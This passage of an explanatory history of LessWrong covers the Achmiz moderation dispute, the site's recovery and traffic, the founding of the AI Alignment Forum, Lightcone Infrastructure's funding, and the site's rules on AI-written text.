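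Achmiz replied that he and the moderators disagreed about how a forum should work, not that he had failed to learn anything. He said that the moderators themselves had started most of the enormous threads about his behaviour and kept them going. Habryka had compared him to someone who disrupts a mathematics seminar with questions that are easy to answer. In response, Achmiz invited readers to look up the times he had asked for examples and count how often anyone could readily give them. He denied ever calling for authors to be censured, and said that the team could have tried an ignore button, separate sections with different standards of rigour, or explicit rules against certain comments.

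### Did he drive authors away?

Habryka had also written that many top authors named Achmiz as a top reason for not posting or commenting. Achmiz said that there were no confirmed examples, and Habryka then produced one from Sabien. Davis, a friend of Achmiz, later collected what authors had said and contacted Alexander himself:

| Author | What the author said about Achmiz |
|---|---|
| Duncan Sabien | Kept an essay off LessWrong because of him |
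| Elizabeth van Nostrand | Thought it would be good if he left |
| Trinley Goldenberg | Found his comments sneering and thanked the moderators for the ban |
| DirectedEvolution | Named him as one of three people who made the site worse for them, but opposed sitewide bans for causing discomfort |
| Lukas Gloor | Found his questions off-putting in 2023, but thought author bans were a good solution |
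| Scott Alexander | Had no direct opinion and remembered no personal experience of him |
| Jacob Falkovich | Wrote in 2018 that a negative impression had become positive |

Habryka had listed Alexander and Falkovich as discouraged authors. He said he remembered discussing Achmiz with Alexander in about 2019, and Alexander deferred to his memory. Davis concluded that Sabien was the only unambiguous example and that Habryka's reports of private complaints were unreliable.

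The public record shows that several established authors disliked Achmiz's comments, but it doesn't support the claim that "many top authors" left because of him. The record is probably incomplete, since authors who leave don't always explain why. In 2023 Arnold recalled complaints from seven non-staff users with more than 2,000 karma. One had left, and three or four others said they took part less or couldn't have certain conversations on the site. Nobody outside the team can check this. Habryka said that he would have banned Achmiz even without complaints from prominent authors. Davis replied that if the comments were as harmful as Habryka believed, one should expect such complaints.

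### Davis's case against the ban

Davis published his reply of about 18,000 words on LessWrong on 30 May 2026. He argued that author bans were enough. Eight users had already banned Achmiz from their posts, and the software enforced the bans whether or not Achmiz approved. Davis thought Achmiz's comments about these bans were reasonable, since they mostly discussed the policy, explained why he could no longer reply, or answered people who were talking about him. Davis also said that Habryka had misrepresented Achmiz's views on replying. Achmiz had clarified on the same day in 2020 that authors had no specific obligation to post a reply, and that someone else could answer the question. In 2023 he had told people to downvote and ignore any comment they thought was bad, including his own.

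This argument is strong for established authors but weaker for newcomers, who can't ban anyone from a frontpage post until they have 2,000 karma. Davis suggested that the site could lower or remove that requirement, which would have been less drastic than a three-year ban.

Davis also returned to Salamon's argument for reviving LessWrong as a place where the whole community could talk. Habryka had said he was comfortable running the site with few checks because people could go elsewhere. These positions are hard to combine, because the more LessWrong succeeds as the common meeting place, the more people lose by being excluded from it.

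Critics were assured that they could write their own posts, but this also had limits. When a user called Sting posted to ask which top authors Achmiz had driven away, Habryka unlisted the post and moved it into the comments on his announcement. He didn't want a series of posts reopening the case and taking up another 100 hours of his time. Davis objected that a moderator's convenience was no reason to hide a discussion. Davis's own post remained open to votes and comments.

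Graves, by then a member of Lightcone's board, had defended the ban as part of a change in culture. In the older culture, showing that something blocked the flow of information was almost enough to settle an argument. Graves thought people in the newer culture understood this concern and weighed it against others, while Achmiz and Davis rarely understood the concerns on the other side. Davis answered that being able to describe both sides doesn't make someone right, just as a professor of comparative religion may explain Islam better than most atheists can without refuting atheism.

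Replying under Davis's post, Graves traced their disagreement to the effect a comment has on people. He said Davis and Achmiz seemed to give that effect no weight, while he and Habryka considered it a real drawback. His example was the Royal Society, the scientific society founded in 17th-century England. He said its members paid attention to one another's feelings because they needed people to keep attending and supplying data. Graves admitted he was relying mainly on one historian. Davis was more inclined to credit the experimental method, and worried that talk about such drawbacks gives people an excuse not to get better at taking criticism.

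Another commenter, who had read some of the early scientists' own writings about 20 years before, thought that manners had mattered because they helped people check each other's work. In this commenter's view, the Society had made it normal to repeat other people's experiments and report a different result, so a gentleman did not have to take this as an insult to his honour.

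## Recovery, and the site's part in AI alignment research

A ban from LessWrong mattered in 2025 because people were using the site again. Ruben Bloom, an analyst on the rebuilding team, wrote in *A Brief History of LessWrong* (2019) that activity had recovered from the decline and held steady since the relaunch. This is true of only some kinds of activity.

### What came back

The team's data analysis from the same year covered logged-in users. The number of people publishing posts each month had returned to about 75% of its earlier level, and more newcomers were reading and voting than at any time on the old site. But the number of people commenting was still nowhere near its old level. Other habits had changed too:

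| | Old site | LessWrong 2.0, by 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of a post | about 500 words | about 1,000 words |
| Days per month on which the median user visited | 4–5, until 2014 | 2–3 |
| Newcomers still returning after three months | about 20% | about 5% |

The analyst had little confidence in the last row, which came from a quick look at the data.

The missing comments matter most for Salamon's argument, because she wanted a place where people answer each other. The analyst suspected that people had once used LessWrong for some of the things they now did on Facebook. If so, some of the lost activity was small talk. Many of the old site's most important contributors still logged in to read but wrote much less than before.

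Visits have grown a lot since then. In 2019 Bloom, writing as Ruby, reported over 100,000 visitors a month, about 25,000 of whom went straight to the site's address. In a fundraising appeal of December 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure reported 4.2 million users and 22 million page views for the year. That is about 1.8 million views a month, nearly twice as many as in the old site's busiest month. The growth rate is less clear, because Lightcone put the increase in views over 2024 at around 65% but in the same appeal repeated an estimate from a year earlier of 20 million views a year, which would make the increase only 10%.

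The number of submissions is a poor measure of recovery. It more than tripled in 2025, but much of the new material was AI-generated text that broke the site's rules.

In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, an outside evaluation, Sempere (2021) counted the new users who had earned more than 500 or 1,000 karma and concluded that the community had recovered. Sempere also tried to convert votes into research time, using a rate that is a guess. If 100 votes on posts represent two weeks of a researcher's work, the 40,000 votes of 2020 represent 800 weeks, or roughly 17 researcher-years by Sempere's rounding, which looks like a good return for a team of about six people. At half a week per 100 votes, the total falls to about four years, less than the team's own labour. Sempere also asked how many of the posts people would have published elsewhere if the site had not existed.

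Quality is harder to judge. In November 2025 Lightcone ran Inkhaven, a residency where 41 writers had to publish something every day. They wrote 212 of that month's 748 LessWrong posts, including 11 of the top 20. Their posts averaged 50 karma, against 27.8 for the rest. One reader said the frontpage had felt "corporate" before and was now much more interesting. Karma is an imperfect guide, since residents could vote for each other and established authors' posts start with more points. But the results suggest that LessWrong can still get better writing by organising writers, much as the team did when it asked Yudkowsky for *Inadequate Equilibria* in 2017.

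That book is one reason not to credit the software for the whole recovery, and Habryka has given another. Writers told him they were staying away because they expected the site to decline again, so he promised to keep it healthy for five years. He thinks the visible work on the site reassured people as much as any particular feature did. Public interest in AI can't explain much of the rise in late 2017, five years before ChatGPT, but it probably explains a good deal of the later growth. By 2025, AI chatbots were sending the site hundreds to thousands of visitors a day.

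### A forum for alignment researchers

Alignment had been one of LessWrong's subjects from the start, but from about 2015 the most technical discussion had its own site, agentfoundations.org. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals and to act on them.

The team planned a partly closed replacement. Arnold wrote in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018) that open discussion on LessWrong had let newcomers catch up and take part, but that a semi-private forum would serve some of researchers' needs better. The AI Alignment Forum's launch FAQ estimated that 50 to 100 people worked in the field. No existing site was set up for them to talk to each other, and on the sites where they could, it was unclear what background knowledge a writer could assume.

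The AI Alignment Forum launched on 29 October 2018, after a beta that began in July. It shares its accounts with LessWrong, and posts move between the two sites as follows:

- Only members can post or comment directly on the AI Alignment Forum. Everything they write there also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can reply.
- Members can promote a post or comment from LessWrong to the AI Alignment Forum. Its writer keeps control of it and can answer members' replies to it.
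- Each user has a separate alignment karma score. The AI Alignment Forum shows only this score, while LessWrong also shows a main score that combines karma from both sites.

When a student who knows nobody in the field comments on a research post, the comment appears on LessWrong. If a member of the AI Alignment Forum promotes it, researchers also see it there. The student can then earn alignment karma and use it to vote on the Forum without becoming a full member.

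The first members came from organisations such as MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The team planned to let one moderator at each of the four invite others. Outsiders could apply by pointing to their best work on LessWrong.

The team asked 34 people it had invited to the AI Alignment Forum's beta whether the forum's connection to LessWrong would make them contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant no difference. The average was 3.7, and only one person answered below 3. Together they predicted that they would write about one post and three comments a day. The forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, published shortly before its third anniversary, gave totals of about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or nearly two posts and eight comments a day. Several hundred researchers had contributed by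 then, so these totals don't show whether the original 34 wrote as much as they had predicted.

Habryka (2018) explained in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that one of the forum's main goals was to help new people start doing alignment research. The forum therefore launched with introductory series that together released about one post a day. One of these, *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, is about a gap in standard decision theory, which usually treats an agent like someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game's world and can't be damaged by it. A real AI system is part of the world it reasons about. It is too small to hold a complete model of that world, and it can change itself through its actions. Garrabrant and Demski set out the problems this creates for theories of how an agent should decide, learn and trust its future self.

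*Value Learning*, which Rohin Shah of CHAI wrote and compiled, examines whether an AI could work out what people want by watching them. One difficulty is that the same behaviour fits many combinations of wants and mistakes. For example, someone who misses a train may have misread the timetable or may not have wanted to go.

### A forum instead of a journal

The team considered the AI Alignment Forum an alternative to founding a journal or a conference. It argued in the launch FAQ that an online forum allows much faster and more comprehensive peer review. A donor to Lightcone who had studied philosophy at university similarly said that replies came quickly on LessWrong, whereas writing about AI risk for academic journals took ten times as long per paper, followed by years of waiting for publication and then for replies from strangers.

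Some evidence suggests that the forum made the field easier to enter. Lightcone Infrastructure estimates that learning enough from public material to contribute took over 200 hours in 2017, if it was possible at all, and 20 to 30 hours by 2020. Shah wrote in 2020 that the forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10", though Shah had written some of those materials.

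Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, surveyed people it considered promising in AI safety and related fields about what had influenced them. About 200 people responded in 2020 and 350 in 2023. From the 2020 answers, Open Philanthropy estimated the cost of each unit of impact at $46 for LessWrong 2.0, $88 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism together with its forum. Eli Rose, who worked on Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, considered the surveys good evidence of a large influence but bad at detecting harm, since people whom LessWrong had put off the field were unlikely to be in the sample. The surveys also can't show whether the same discussions would have gone better on another site.

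Nobody has to do this kind of review, which is its weakness. A journal asks particular people to check a proof or an experiment before publication. On a forum, a post may get a hundred upvotes from people who found it interesting and no reply from anyone who checked it. The reviewers are also a small group that chooses its own members. In 2021, by Sempere's estimate, MIRI employees had written about a quarter of LessWrong's most upvoted posts, so a researcher who thought MIRI's approach was mistaken was writing for an audience partly trained by MIRI. But only about 3 of the 14 users who had joined since the start of 2019 and earned 500 karma worked at organisations linked to effective altruism, which suggests that outsiders could earn a reputation, at least on LessWrong.

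Insularity may also affect how others receive the ideas. The same donor worried that powerful people might dismiss the risk of misaligned AI because they associated it with "nerdy weirdos" rather than eminent professors, and that this harm could outweigh all the good LessWrong had done.

Some researchers now want a journal after all. *An Alignment Journal* announced plans for one, with an editorial board of respected alignment researchers. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, is on its advisory board. He also has profiles on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, so the journal is likely to draw on many of the same people and add the formal review that the forum lacks.

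### Who pays for it

The team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure on 30 September 2021, as its work expanded beyond websites. It was at first legally part of CFAR and later became a separate nonprofit. It now also runs Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, and it built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress.

LessWrong alone costs more than $1 million a year, over ten times the grants that started the rebuilding. Lightcone estimates that advertising would bring in about $40,000. It therefore depends on donations, and in 2025 it spent $3.1 million of them:

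| Use of donations, 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| LessWrong and other projects | $1.7 million |
| Lighthaven's 2024 mortgage interest, paid a year late | $1.0 million |
| Lighthaven's costs beyond its own income | $0.4 million |

Few large funders are left. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, and Lightcone later had to settle with its estate. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped provide $1.7 million for the settlement, partly as an advance on future donations. As a result, Lightcone receives only half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund, its main institutional supporter, recommends for it until it has paid off $1.29 million.

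Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, stopped funding Lightcone after its own main donor withdrew from the area. Lightcone says its former funders still consider it highly cost-effective. Rose thought LessWrong had done a lot of good, but Open Philanthropy had not decided whether to continue the grants, and Rose did not know what it would have chosen. Rose also thought the benefit of each extra dollar probably falls off faster at LessWrong than at many other grantees, because users write most of the site's content. Even so, Rose said donors who share Lightcone's goals and approach could reasonably count it among their best options.

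Others have judged the site separately from Lightcone, the organisation that runs it. Mikhail Samin, who advised against donating, argued that running LessWrong costs much less than Lightcone spends and that the community has better standards than the organisation. Another commenter called the existing site immensely valuable but thought new features might make it worse.

Lightcone Infrastructure needed about $2 million for 2026 and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. In June 2026, its page *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155, only about $57,000 above that minimum, though the page may not have counted every donation.

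### Shared code and imported articles

The Effective Altruism Forum also adopted the new code, to solve the kind of trouble LessWrong had been in. Trike was going to stop hosting its old software at the end of 2018. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which ran the forum, considered repairing the old code, adapting a standard product or writing something new. It chose LessWrong's code because the LessWrong team had already solved similar problems and moved a similar database. CEA planned to keep its copy close to the original so that improvements to one site would reach the other.

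Mistakes could spread in the same way. One commenter feared that LessWrong's karma system was subtly damaging people's motivation, as Facebook likes do, and didn't want both communities to run the same experiment. CEA acknowledged that weighted votes were more "elitist" but thought they would help maintain standards.

In February 2025 LessWrong imported the alignment articles from Arbital, a platform for explanations. Newcomers could then find these articles, many of them by Yudkowsky, on the same site as current research. AI has become LessWrong's best-known subject, and Lightcone described much of its work in 2025 as helping people understand what powerful AI will mean.

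### Text written by AI

AI has also become one of the site's main moderation problems. Under its first policy, in 2025, authors who used a language model to help them write were supposed to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The team later admitted that this had amounted to a ban, which it enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

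In early 2026, LessWrong adopted a rule that authors must put any text a language model wrote or substantially revised into a marked block that names the model. The rule doesn't cover a model's help with light editing, code or research, as long as the author writes the words. Detection software scores the rest of each post, and the site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold, including those by established users.

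The team's reason is that readers treat a post as testimony. If someone writes "I was surprised by this result", readers learn something about the result from the writer's surprise. If a model added that sentence, readers are misled because nobody was surprised. The writer may also be unable to defend a claim that the model strengthened or weakened while editing.

Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, objected that the rule covered several of his own widely read posts. Nanda dictates a draft, has a model rewrite it in his style, and edits the result. He thought readers would assume that text in a marked block was worthless, and suggested letting authors declare that they stood by every word. A moderator replied that people, including many with high karma, are surprisingly bad at judging whether they do. But the moderators had no complaint about Nanda's posts,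 which had scored zero on their detector, and said light editing of dictation was fine.

So in practice the rule depends partly on whether AI text is noticeable. It works well against the many careless submissions but protects testimony less well, because a skilled author can publish a model's opinions in convincing prose.

The Effective Altruism Forum chose a milder rule than LessWrong's. It first asked authors to disclose AI writing, but some disclosed trivial uses and others claimed to have edited text they had barely touched. Since July 2026, software has labelled posts there as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, and readers decide whether to open them (EA Forum, 2026). An AI-written essay that LessWrong would reject because its author hadn't marked it as such can still appear on the EA Forum with a label.
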